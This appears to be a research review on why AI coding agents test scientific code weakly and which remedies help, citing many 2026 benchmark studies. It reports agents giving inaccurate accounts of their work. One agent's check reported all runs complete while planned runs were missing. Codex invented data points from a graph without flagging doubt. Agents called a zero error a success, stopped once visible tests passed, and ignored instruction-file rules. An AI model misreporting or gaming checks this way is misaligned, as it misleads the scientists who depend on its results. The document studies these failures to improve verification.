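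The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), includes two such checks. The prediction combines separate factors for the initial collision (H), the jets of particles (J) and the low-energy radiation (S). Each factor depends on an energy scale that the physicist chooses freely, so that scale must cancel from the final result. This requires

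γ_H = γ_J + γ_S,

where each γ describes how one factor changes with the scale. The ln 3 terms in the three are −2𝒞·ln 3, −4𝒞·ln 3 and +2𝒞·ln 3, where 𝒞 is a constant from the theory of the strong force. They balance because −4 + 2 = −2. If Claude had lost the term from γ_J alone, the two sides would differ by 4𝒞·ln 3 and the check would have failed.

For the other check, the physicist expands the result for a weak force and compares it with Catani and Webber's published formula. The comparison depends on γ_J + 2γ_S, in which the ln 3 terms cancel. Both checks would therefore pass even if Claude had left ln 3 out of all three factors. Calculating one of the factors independently would expose that mistake.

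## Why agents check too little or too weakly

There are at least seven plausible explanations for agents' weak checking, and several may be true at once. The two best supported by evidence are that training rewards correct programs more directly than good tests, and that agents often fail to apply what they know to their own work. However, most of the direct experiments were on ordinary software rather than scientific code.

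### No error message

A silent failure produces no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to look for a mistake. This is only part of the explanation, because agents often respond poorly even when evidence of a mistake is in front of them.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study of agents that ran real and simulated chemistry experiments, for example to identify the chemicals in an unknown solution. In 68 percent of 619 tasks, the agents ignored evidence at least once. When a result contradicted their conclusion, they successfully revised it in only 26 percent of cases. The study did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so the rates may be lower for current agents.

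In an older example from office software, *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tried to switch from a chat with Mike to a chat with Mark. The click failed and the screen still showed the chat with Mike, but the agent sent him the message about Mark's password anyway. The agent in *OSWorld-Science* that saw zero drag in a fluid simulator and misdiagnosed it made a similar mistake.

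Researchers could measure how much the lack of a warning matters by giving agents two versions of a faulty simulation. Both would print the same wrong numbers, but one would also print a warning. If agents miss such faults mainly because there is no warning, they should find the fault far more often in the version with one.

### Rewards for correct programs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. For programming tasks, the reward often depends on whether the program passes supplied tests. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), many developers regard test results as the most reliable signal, but if the tests accept a wrong program, training reinforces the behaviour that produced it.

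Such a reward does not depend on the tests an agent writes for itself. Good tests still help indirectly, because they let the agent find mistakes before it submits. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much agents learn from this indirect benefit.

Researchers trained a model with about 30 billion parameters to repair bugs in open-source software. They continued the training from one starting point with different rewards, keeping the bugs and the number of updates and attempts the same. One version earned rewards only for correct patches. Others also earned rewards for tests that rejected wrong patches. The researchers made these wrong patches by altering the agent's own patch or took them from its other attempts at the same bug.

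| Reward | Bugs fixed at first attempt | Correct patches among those the agent's test accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct patches and good tests | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with credit for individual assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding the agent only for correct patches made it better at fixing bugs but hardly improved its tests by this measure, yielding about a ninth of the improvement seen with the full reward. A second measure was the share of wrong patches in a fixed collection that the tests rejected. That share rose from 73 to 78 percent when the agent was rewarded only for correct patches and to 87 percent with the full reward, so correct patches alone accounted for about a third of the improvement.

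The two goals can also conflict. When Mohsin and colleagues gave correct patches less weight in the reward, the figure in the last column rose to 43.2 percent, but the agent fixed only 38.9 percent of the bugs.

This is limited evidence about scientific code because it comes from software repair. It also can't show how companies trained the much larger models in other studies. A more relevant test would use the same design with numerical mistakes, such as a missing term in an equation.

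Indirect evidence comes from *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight agents 119 repair and integration tasks from 98 scientific software projects in 20 fields. In one task, a program gave different energies for two descriptions of the same crystal. The agents could run some tests, but hidden tests decided whether their solutions were correct. Average scores on the visible tests were between 93 and 100 percent, but the best agent, Claude Opus 5, passed all the hidden tests on only 48 percent of tasks.

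Agents that stop once the supplied tests pass would produce this pattern, but so would agents that check carefully and misunderstand the science, because hidden tests would catch both. Xu and colleagues sorted 639 failed repairs by cause and attributed only 98 (15 percent) to treating the visible symptom or score without tracing the underlying fault.

### Test writing as a separate skill

A model that writes good programs may still write poor tests. Besides their agent runs, Hamdi and colleagues measured the two skills separately. Each of 15 models wrote programs for the 17 finite element tasks and, in separate trials, tests for the same tasks. In each trial, the model had one response and could not run code. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected every faulty program assigned to it, none of which the model had seen.

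| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 48.7% |
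| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 44.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

The two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. The three best test writers were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranked 11th at writing programs. Skill at writing tests may therefore depend partly on how a company trains its models.

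An agent's skill at writing code and its skill at testing that code can differ widely, even on one subject. When Claude Fable 5.1 was given the shape functions for a plate, it wrote a correct plate solver in all five trials, but none of its tests for that solver succeeded. When it had to write the shape functions itself, it got them right in only two of five trials, yet all its tests for them succeeded.

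Fable's average is low partly because it scored zero on five tasks, three of which were versions of the plate solver. Without those three, Fable would have scored about 61 percent and GPT-6 Astra about 85 percent, so the gap would remain. The score does not distinguish tests that reject correct programs from tests that accept faulty ones.

Agents that were good at writing tests still submitted wrong programs. Luna scored 74.3 percent for its tests, but 41 percent of the programs it submitted as an agent were wrong. Kimi K3 scored only 42.7 percent for its tests, and 26 percent of its programs were wrong. This may be because the test-writing tasks described what each test should check, while an agent has to decide that for itself. Narrow tests were the most common weakness in the failed runs.

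Hamdi and colleagues suggest comparing agents with and without reusable checking tools. If agents did much better with the tools, the main difficulty would be building checks. If they ignored the tools or applied them to the wrong cases, the main difficulty would be choosing which checks to use.

### Knowledge that agents don't apply

Some agents miss errors that they can identify when asked. Nguyen's agent kept its tuned parameter α until he asked where it came from, and only then confirmed that it had no basis in the theory. Physics students likewise seldom checked special cases unprompted, even when their homework had suggested it.

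When a supervisor asks about a specific parameter, the question also hints that the parameter may be wrong, since supervisors are more likely to ask about parameters that look suspicious. To test this fairly, researchers would also ask the same question about correct parameters and count how often the agent abandoned them.

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) studies a related failure, in which agents get a correct-looking result but explain it wrongly. The agents had simulations of muons and electrons passing a light detector in ice and had to find a way to tell the two particles apart by when the light arrived. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within 1 nanosecond of the first, which at 10 metres is about 37 percent for muons and 17 percent for electrons. The share is higher for muons because part of a muon's straight track sends its light directly at the detector in a sharp early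 pulse, whereas an electron's light spreads over about 10 nanoseconds.

In five open-ended runs with Claude Opus 4.6, no agent found this measure. Three calculated a similar one, the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's own time range. At 10 metres, this share was 92 percent for electrons and 69 percent for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produced the sharper early pulse, when in fact muons did.

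The result was an artefact of the number of photons. An electron event had about eight times as many as an event from the other particle, so it was more likely to include a few very late ones, which stretched its time range. If the last photon arrives after 100 nanoseconds, for example, the first quarter of the range lasts 25 nanoseconds, long enough to include nearly all the others. At 25 metres, where both particles produced about four photons per event, both shares were 51 percent.

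When Eulig supplied the good measure and the physics behind it, all five agents used it correctly. This shows they could do the calculation, but not that they would have known to choose it. Some agents more clearly failed to use what they knew in runs where a five-step procedure required them to ask what could be wrong. Two of the five correctly explained why muon light has a late tail, which implies that the measure needs a narrow time window, but neither chose one.

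Agents also seemed stricter with other people's claims than with their own. In another set of five runs, Eulig planted a false statement about electrons in the instructions, and every agent rejected it after looking at the data. One of them then justified its preferred measure by stating that muon arrival times had a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

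The five-step procedure appeared to help Claude, which gave wrong explanations in none of five runs with it and three of five without it. But the procedure also fixed the distances the agents had to simulate, so the improvement may not have come from asking what could be wrong. Four of the five agents also chose measures without giving a physical explanation, so under Eulig's rules their runs couldn't count as wrong explanations. Two Gemini models each tried the procedure once, and both gave wrong explanations. The counts are small and Eulig assigned all the labels alone, so they are evidence that the failure happens but not a reliable estimate of how often.

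### Telling agents to test

If agents simply don't think of testing, an instruction to test should help. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied that instruction for four models on 500 software bugs. The standard prompt included one line recommending tests of edge cases, and the other prompts encouraged or discouraged writing new test files.

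When asked to start or stop writing test files, the agents did so on 37 to 93 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. But the number of bugs fixed changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and no change was statistically significant. Token use or the number of model calls changed substantially for three of the models.

More test files did not noticeably improve the agents' repairs, perhaps because the tests were weak or because the agents could check their work in other ways, such as running a project's existing tests or trying out a line of code without saving a file. The models date from late 2025. Bugs in ordinary software often come with a clear description of the correct behaviour, which research code may lack.

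The result is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that telling models to check their own simulation inputs raised their scores only slightly. Schwartz, by contrast, found bugs with every specific check he asked for. A useful experiment on scientific code would therefore give models the same tasks with a prompt that doesn't mention checking, one that makes a general request to verify, and one that names a check, such as halving the grid spacing.

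### The same misreading in the program and the test

An agent that misunderstands the task may build the same mistake into its tests. Hamdi and colleagues found this in 28.5 percent of the failed runs they examined. It can happen even when the agent is diligent and skilled at testing.

Running an agent's tests on a correct reference program can show whether the tests share the code's misreading or are too narrow to expose it. In the steel bar example from the previous section, the correct stress is 409 megapascals and the misreading gives 425. A test that expects 425 accepts the agent's faulty program and rejects the correct one, while a test that covers only stresses below yield accepts both. Researchers could run agents' tests on correct programs to see which problem is more common, without a judge having to interpret the trajectory.

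A check can also miss an omission when it relies on the same incomplete list as the work it checks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to carry out follow-up studies that scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, had proposed for their own papers. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical kernel at each of two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run listed in the launch script had finished. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four runs in the original plan had never started. Comparing the results with that plan would have revealed the missing runs.

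### Missing scientific knowledge

An agent can't compare a result with a known limit if it doesn't know the limit. Xu and colleagues assigned each failed repair to one of four classes:

- *Knowledge:* the agent used a wrong or incomplete scientific concept or definition.
- *Surface repair:* it treated the symptom without finding the cause.
- *Incomplete repair:* it corrected one part of the software but not the parts that interact with it.
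- *Generalization:* it handled the case it could see but not others governed by the same principle.

| Model | Knowledge | Surface repair | Incomplete repair | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 2 | 21 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 13 | 21 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 14 | 22 | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 14 | 24 | 23 |
| Nex N2 | 31 | 14 | 23 | 22 |
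| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23 | 14 | 48 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 26 | 15 | 33 | 28 |
| All models | 177 | 98 | 211 | 153 |

Missing or wrong knowledge was the main cause of 28 percent of the failures, fewer than incomplete repairs caused. The share was 41 percent for Claude Opus 5, which failed least often, but only 22 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the second-best model, so it is unclear whether gaps in knowledge matter more once a model makes fewer other mistakes. The classes also overlap, because an agent that fails to extend a principle to a new case may not have understood the principle.

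Xu and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by supplying extra scientific information, such as equations, expected properties and excerpts from papers. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 15 of 91 tasks without the information and 21 with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 33 without it and 29 with it. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight tasks only with the information and twelve only without it, and in some cases it seemed to settle on the supplied explanation too early.

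Both versions of each task included the scientific context needed to solve it, so the experiment can't rule out missing knowledge as a cause. But it shows that giving an agent more information about the science won't necessarily lead to a correct repair.

### Budgets and forgotten instructions

Checking uses tokens and time, so an agent near its limit might skip it. Each run that Hamdi and colleagues studied could use up to two million tokens, 200 steps and two hours. Limits stopped 83 of the 510 OpenHands runs and 9 of the 510 SimpleAgent runs. Most of these stopped runs produced no program, so they don't explain why other agents submitted wrong ones.

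Many agents stop with plenty of their budget left. In the OpenFOAM tasks described earlier, failed runs typically ended with 66 steps unused. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and restarted each agent up to five times if it judged its own work incomplete. For a given agent, longer runs met no more of the scientists' conditions than shorter ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically worked for 19.5 hours and met 52 percent of the conditions specific to the research question, while GPT-5.6 Sol typically worked for 2.9 hours and met 75 percent.

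The runs in these comparisons also differed in other ways. Mohsin and colleagues came closer to varying the budget itself by letting an agent review its finished patch up to three times. With these reviews, the agent took 4.6 times as many steps as it did in a single attempt, but it fixed 184 of 500 bugs instead of 189. The agent changed nothing in about four out of five reviews.

Agents may also lose track of what they were supposed to do during long runs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at largely autonomous machine-learning research, three of which failed. Over long tasks, the agents forgot earlier decisions and ran baseline experiments with settings that differed from the plan. They also described an average error of exactly zero as a successful result. Training models to be agreeable may encourage such optimism, but the paper offers this only as a guess and has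 no counts or controlled comparisons.

Researchers could separate forgetting from the other explanations by repeating the checking instructions just before the agent submits its work. If the agent had simply forgotten them, the reminder should help much more in long runs than in short ones.

### Missing checks or weak ones

Whether agents still "rarely" check their work depends on what counts as a check. Ordinary software tests were already common in late 2025. Chen and colleagues found that, under the standard prompt, five of six models wrote test files on 62 to 99 percent of tasks. The sixth, GPT-5.2, wrote them on only 2.4 percent of tasks but fixed nearly as many bugs as the best model.

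Many of those tests were weak. In test files from the five models that wrote them regularly, lines that printed a value outnumbered assertions. Printing can help an agent notice something odd, but it does not make the agent specify an expected answer. In the experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, the median test had no assertions before training, so it could not reject a wrong value. After the full training, it had 11.

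Newer models seem to rarely skip testing entirely, at least on well-specified programming tasks. All 249 failed runs in the finite element study included a check, even though only the SimpleAgent prompt told agents to test. *Into the Unknown* also found inadequate checking in research projects. In 58 of the 64 trajectories examined, the agent had treated a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

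PRBench found that checks against exact solutions, convergence rates or limiting cases were largely absent in models from early 2026. None of this evidence shows that agents now use these three checks regularly. The finite element study counted checks of any kind, so the apparent change from missing tests to weak ones may come partly from a broader definition of a check. A direct comparison would count each kind of check in old and new models on the same tasks.

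The newest models seem more careful about what they report. Lee and colleagues also checked whether the papers' claims matched the code and the recorded results. GPT-6 Astra met all of these conditions on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents did not meet them all on any paper. The scientists had stated all the conditions in the instructions, so the agents that failed had been told what to check.

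## What makes agents' checking more reliable

Checking becomes more reliable when the agent that wrote the code no longer decides alone whether it is correct. The check can come from a second agent, an established program, a set of fixed rules or a human expert. For example, GPT-6 Astra got 79 of 85 finite element programs right with a second agent as tester, compared with 70 on its own. But nobody has compared these remedies on the same tasks, and each misses some errors.

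### A separate tester

Agents' tests often shared the mistakes in their programs, so Hamdi and colleagues tried dividing the work between two agents, a coder and a tester. Both received the specification of the task, but neither saw the other's conversation history. They worked in a loop:

1. The coder writes the program and may run its own code up to three times before handing over a version.
2. The tester receives a compiled copy without the source code, and writes tests based on the specification.
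3. The tester sends back written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves.
4. The coder revises the program, and the tester reruns its tests on the new version.

Only the tester could submit a program, and the program first had to pass all the tester's current tests. This rule prevents the late, untested edits described earlier. Hiding the source code makes it harder for the tester to adopt the coder's misreading, and hiding the tests makes it harder for the coder to write a program that merely passes them.

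Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each took both roles, with five attempts at each of the 17 tasks:

| Setup | Correct programs | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, one response | 70 of 85 | 68.8% |
| Fable alone, one response | 74 of 85 | 79.4% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 79 of 85 | 88.8% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 75 of 85 | 84.7% |

Pass^3 is the estimated probability that three independent attempts at a task all succeed. If four of five attempts at a task are correct, 4 of the 10 possible sets of three contain no failure, so Pass^3 is 40 percent. The measure suits scientific code because a scientist who runs an agent once often can't tell whether the result is correct.

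Astra gained much more from a tester than Fable did. Fable wrote only one more correct program with a tester than without one, and its Pass^3 rose mainly because its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks.

The pair also had advantages besides a separate tester. It could run code, try up to 50 versions and use two million tokens in total, while each model alone gave a single response and could not run code. Hamdi and colleagues did not run Astra or Fable as a single agent with similar tools. For other models, the simpler of the two single-agent harnesses raised Pass^3 from 66 to 77 percent (Claude Opus 5) and from 52 to 64 percent (GPT-5.6 Sol), but left GPT-5.6 Luna at about 38 percent. Running and revising code may therefore explain part of the pair's gain. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend a comparison with equal computing budgets. They also paired only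 models from different companies, so it is unclear whether two copies of one model would do as well.

#### A solver that matched an exact solution

In one run, Fable wrote a solver for a rubber-like material. Its first version matched an exact solution for a uniform deformation to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Astra then tested the solver with other loads and meshes, and 7 of 15 tests failed. After Fable corrected the tangent, a matrix the solver uses to improve its guess at each step, 4 tests still failed.

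Next, Astra shifted the whole boundary by the same amount. The inside should have moved with it, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an error in the derivative of a shape function. Shape functions determine how much each corner of an element contributes to the movement of a point inside it. The contributions add up to 1 everywhere, so their derivatives must add up to 0. In a one-dimensional element of length 1, for instance, the two derivatives are −1 and 1. If a program uses −0.9 instead of −1, shifting both ends by 2 gives a strain of 0.2, although the element has not stretched.

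The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark. Fable's exact solution had missed both errors because it covered only one kind of deformation.

#### Errors that the testers approved

Across the two pairings, the testers approved 16 wrong programs. Fifteen of these involved the Specht triangle, the plate element whose formulas nearly all the single agents had failed to get right. In eight of the ten attempts to write its shape functions, the tester approved a wrong version. Yet both models had written successful tests for these functions in every trial of the separate test-writing experiment. As with the single agents, the difficulty may be choosing the right tests rather than writing them.

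### A reference implementation

An established program can supply the right answers, which a separate tester would still have to work out. Mishra-Sharma used one called CLASS in the cosmology project described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new program for predicting the cosmic microwave background. The new program was meant to match CLASS to within 0.1 percent, which is about how closely CLASS agrees with CAMB, another established program. A much stricter target would have partly tested whether the new program copied CLASS's numerical choices.

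Like Nguyen's agent, this one kept a log of failed approaches and could trace errors by comparing intermediate results with the reference. Tracing matters because the program is a long chain of calculations, so a small early error changes every later result.

Models sometimes stop before finishing a long task. Mishra-Sharma suggests a loop that sends the agent back to work whenever it says it is done, up to 20 times, until it confirms 0.1 percent accuracy "across the entire parameter range". Covering the full range matters because the agent's early tests used only one set of parameters. For example, space has no overall curvature in the standard cosmological model, so a test at the standard values would pass even if the program handled curvature wrongly.

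After a few days, the new program agreed with CLASS to within 1 percent across its outputs, but it was not accurate enough for production use in some conditions. Mishra-Sharma is not a specialist in this kind of program, and the agent spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. A reference implementation such as CLASS reduces the need for expert knowledge, but someone still has to choose the range of parameters and notice when the agent is stuck.

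A program can match a reference for the wrong reason, as the tuned parameter in CLAX-PT showed. Nguyen proposes a routine "physics audit", in which the agent has to say whether each tuned parameter corresponds to a physical quantity in the theory.

### Tests written by an expert

When no reference program exists, an expert can still write tests that any correct answer must pass. In *Chain of Unit-Physics*, Sharma and Raman gave such tests to a group of agents calculating how long hot hydrogen takes to ignite. A coding agent wrote four versions of the program at a time, and the system dropped versions with low model confidence. A second agent installed missing software and ran the remaining versions, and a third applied the expert's tests. When a version failed, a supervising agent revised the plan.

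Four of five runs produced a correct program, typically after five or six rounds. The fifth used up its budget, so its failure was visible. The generated program's results differed from those of an expert's program by an average of 0.003 percent between 1,300 and 2,400 kelvin.

The system's two models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B, failed the same task without the tests. But they also could not run code in those trials, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. Sharma and Raman tried only this one task, and the models are now old.

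Expert tests catch only what the expert thought to test. The program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for this task was meant to keep the gas at constant volume, but it calculated the temperature with the formula for constant pressure. Sharma and Raman list five typical tests for such a problem:

- The mass fractions sum to 1.
- The gas law holds.
- All values stay within physical limits.
- The amount of nitrogen stays constant.
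- The units are right.

A program with only the constant-pressure mistake could pass all five. Checking that the gas's total internal energy stays constant would expose the mistake, because a sealed, insulated container of fixed volume neither gains nor loses energy.

Another faulty program defined ignition as the moment when the gas had warmed by 100 degrees. Even the energy test would miss this mistake, because the simulated gas can behave correctly while the program reports the wrong ignition time. Sharma and Raman argue that if a wrong program passes, the fault lies in the expert's tests or knowledge. This makes responsibility clear, but every new kind of problem then needs an expert who can anticipate the likely mistakes.

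### Automatic checks of physical laws

Some conditions, such as conservation of mass, apply to so many problems that software can check them without new tests for each one. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes six agents that set up and run simulations in MOOSE. One agent, the Skeptic, tries to show that a finished simulation is wrong by testing it against conservation laws, asymptotic limits and scaling relations.

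Manna and colleagues applied the system to two problems. In the first, small crystals in copper grow by absorbing their neighbours. In the simplest theory of this process, the average crystal area increases at a constant rate. In the second, an alloy separates into iron-rich and chromium-rich regions, and the total amount of chromium must not change.

Such checks can still miss a wrong coefficient. If a simulation lets the boundaries between copper crystals move twice as easily as they should, the crystals grow twice as fast, but a plot of area against time is still a straight line. The Skeptic would also have to know the correct slope to catch the error.

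*AutoMOOSE* (2026), a later paper on the same software, still advises human inspection for new kinds of physics and for results intended for publication. The system automatically repairs a simulation only when a limited correction is justified, such as changing a time step that makes the calculation diverge.

#### Rules that build the input

Checks can reject a wrong simulation without producing a right one. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, measured this with simulations of carbon dioxide stored underground. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write input files for the GEOS simulator, adding help in stages and running 20 attempts at each stage. They accepted a simulation only if it finished, passed the physical checks and matched the request.

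| Help for the model | Valid input files | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Documentation, examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The above, plus automatic corrections to the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The above, plus starting conditions and well settings calculated by fixed rules | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The documentation fixed the invalid files, but the simulations succeeded only when ordinary code calculated the physical set-up. For example, the code calculated the starting pressure from the fluid's density instead of leaving the model to estimate it. Someone has to write these rules for each kind of physics. Taverniers and colleagues also used the two test problems while developing the rules, so the perfect score does not measure how well the system would handle unfamiliar problems.

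#### The right physics for the wrong request

Checking that a simulation obeys physical laws doesn't show whether it is the simulation the user wanted. In one test, a model was asked to simulate injecting 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitoring the site until day 3,650. Its files used 10 or 5 kilograms per second and did not stop the injection on time. At 10 kilograms per second for all 3,650 days, the total would be about 3.15 billion kilograms, more than 12 times the requested 252 million. The mass check still passed because the amount stored matched the amount injected.

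Taverniers and colleagues responded with fidelity checks, which compare both the input file and the results with the request. They also used fixed code to set the injection schedule. Five new runs then passed all the checks.

Physical checks on the output missed other errors too. Taverniers and colleagues planted seven defects and switched off the checks that normally run before the simulation. Five of the simulations stopped or failed the later checks, but two passed:

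- One had a negative density for the solid rock. The output check looked only at the density of the fluid.
- In the other, the sealing rock above the reservoir let fluid through as easily as the reservoir itself. That value is normal for rock, but not for a seal.

Neither defect changed the checked results enough to fail within the simulated time.

Numerical errors can also go undetected. When the researchers made the first time step 1,000 times longer and turned off a feature that stabilises the solver, the simulation still passed every physical check, even though its results differed from the original by up to 8.6 percent. They found the difference by comparing the two runs, but a user with a new problem would have no original run to compare against and would need to test smaller time steps.

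Fidelity checks depend on reading the request correctly. In this system, the language model extracts the requested values, so a misreading could affect both the simulation and any check that uses those values. In MooseBench, an automatic checker's reports made some inputs worse because the model had written an incorrect specification.

#### Checking the residual, and the Judge Agent

*AutoNumerics* (Du, Sun and Yang, 2026) uses the residual, the amount by which an answer fails to satisfy the equation, to check answers when no exact solution is known. On 24 test problems, most of which had exact solutions, eleven of the system's answers were accurate to about one part in a million or better, but two had errors of 61 and 98 percent.

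Du and colleagues require the generated program to calculate its own residual. If an agent left the u′ term out of the heated-rod equation, it could leave the same term out of the residual, which would then be close to zero even though the solution was wrong. Separate code based on the original equation should calculate the residual.

In the Judge Agent paper, Yang claims that automatic mathematical checks cut silent failures from 42 to 1.5 percent across 134 test cases. Yang, the paper's sole author, is a member of NextGen PlatformAI, the company developing the system, and acknowledges a significant conflict of interest. Independent groups have not yet tested the system on new problems.

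### Written rules and human review

Many software projects now include a file of instructions for agents. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* describes how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used one while adding two test cases to TMAP8. TMAP8 predicts how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. The rules required the agent to run tests, record its work and link every change to a written explanation. The person directing the agent counted as the author, and another person, not an agent, had to review the result.

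The first case came from an experiment on a ceramic damaged by neutrons. The damage creates defects that trap tritium, and heating heals the defects and releases the tritium. The published description left out the term for this release, −k·C, where C is the amount of trapped tritium and k is the rate of healing. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, also omitted it, so the simulation kept too much tritium trapped as the defects healed.

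The code would probably have passed a conservation check, because the missing term only moves tritium from the trapped state to the free one. A separate tester working from the same paper could have left it out too. The researchers found the omission through human review and extensive testing, and say that automatic checks alone did not reveal it.

Later they fitted the model's parameters to the measurements, which reduced its error from 23 to 9 percent. If they had fitted them before finding the missing term, the fit might have hidden part of the mistake, much as the tuned parameter did in CLAX-PT.

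In the second case, the researchers asked Codex to read data points from a published graph. It skipped some points and made up others without expressing any doubt. The error was especially harmful because the points were to serve as the oracle for testing a simulation, so a correct simulation could have failed and a wrong one could have passed. The researchers had to read the graph by hand.

During long sessions, the agents also neglected rules written in the instruction file. The researchers recommend enforcing essential rules with a pre-commit hook, a program that runs automatically when someone saves a version of the code. A hook can reject a version if the record of the session is missing, whether or not the agent remembers the rule. It can also run a test, but it can't detect that a term is missing from the source paper.

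The work took about 6 hours, compared with 4 to 5 days for a similar case without an agent, though this was not a controlled comparison. The researchers also say the rules made invented content less frequent, but they did not run the same cases without the rules. Faster coding shifts more of the work to reviewers, who have to check more code and documentation.

### An expert's checklist

The developers of TMAP8 needed a reviewer who could question the physics. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) made this kind of review more systematic in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, a study of scripts for LAMMPS, which simulates the movement of atoms. Eight language models each wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks, without running them.

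Software first checked the syntax of each script, then ran the simulation for ten steps. Experts also prepared a checklist for each task, covering settings such as atomic spacing, temperature, time step and the size of the simulated box.

| Task | Passed the grammar check | Ran for ten steps as written | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring aluminium to room temperature and pressure | 76 of 80 | 61 | 58 |
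| Heat nickel until it melts | 69 of 80 | 26 | 23 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target | 48 of 80 | 11 | 1 |

Most scripts that ran were correct on the first two tasks, but 10 of the 11 that ran on the third were wrong. So a short run is a much weaker sign of correctness on a harder task. Experts checked the scripts from the five older models by hand, while software applied the checklist to scripts from the three newer models.

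Many of the mistakes in the third task were in the geometry or the units. The projectile was supposed to travel at 2 kilometres per second, or 2,000 metres per second. Some scripts gave the speed as 2000, but LAMMPS was using ångströms per picosecond, so the correct value was 20. The projectile would have travelled at 200 kilometres per second. The grammar check can't detect this, because 2000 is a valid number.

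Holbrook and colleagues then turned the automatic stages into a tool that agents could use while writing code. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote one script for each of three tasks, and five of the six scripts were correct. Without the tool, all ten of Opus 4.7's attempts at the third task had been wrong. But the tool prompted few repairs, because the agents' first scripts already passed most of its checks. The improvement may have come partly from working as agents or from the tool's guide to common errors, and six scripts are too few to tell.

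In the sixth script, Sonnet multiplied the box size by the atomic spacing one extra time. Each side was 3.3 times too long, so the volume was about 36 times too large. The script passed the automatic stages, but an expert found the mistake.

Experts can also recognise when a script that looks wrong is correct. Opus started the aluminium atoms at 600 kelvin, although the target was 300. This can be sensible, because atoms that start in a perfect crystal soon convert about half of their kinetic energy into potential energy. A rule that the starting temperature must equal the target would have rejected the script.

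### What each remedy needs and misses

| Remedy | What people must supply | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tester | A precise specification | Mistakes in the specification, and cases neither agent thinks to test |
| Reference implementation | A trusted program, a tolerance and a range of inputs | Mistakes in the reference, and errors at untested inputs |
| Expert-written tests | New tests for each kind of problem | Mistakes the expert did not anticipate |
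| Automatic physical checks | General laws and limits, plus the requested settings | A valid simulation of the wrong problem, and some numerical errors |
| Project rules and human review | A reviewer who knows the physics | Mistakes the reviewer overlooks |
| Expert checklist | A list for each task and time to inspect the scripts | Wrong settings that are not on the list |

The remedies need human work at different times. Someone can write a conservation check once and use it on hundreds of simulations, but a reviewer has to examine each new program from scratch. A separate tester needs the least ongoing attention, but the researchers in the finite element experiment had already written unusually detailed specifications.

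Remedies are worth combining when they fail for different reasons. In the carbon dioxide example, a second check of mass conservation would have added nothing, while a comparison with the requested injection rate exposed the error. A second agent reading the same paper might not have helped find the missing tritium term, but a physicist or measurements of the released tritium could have.

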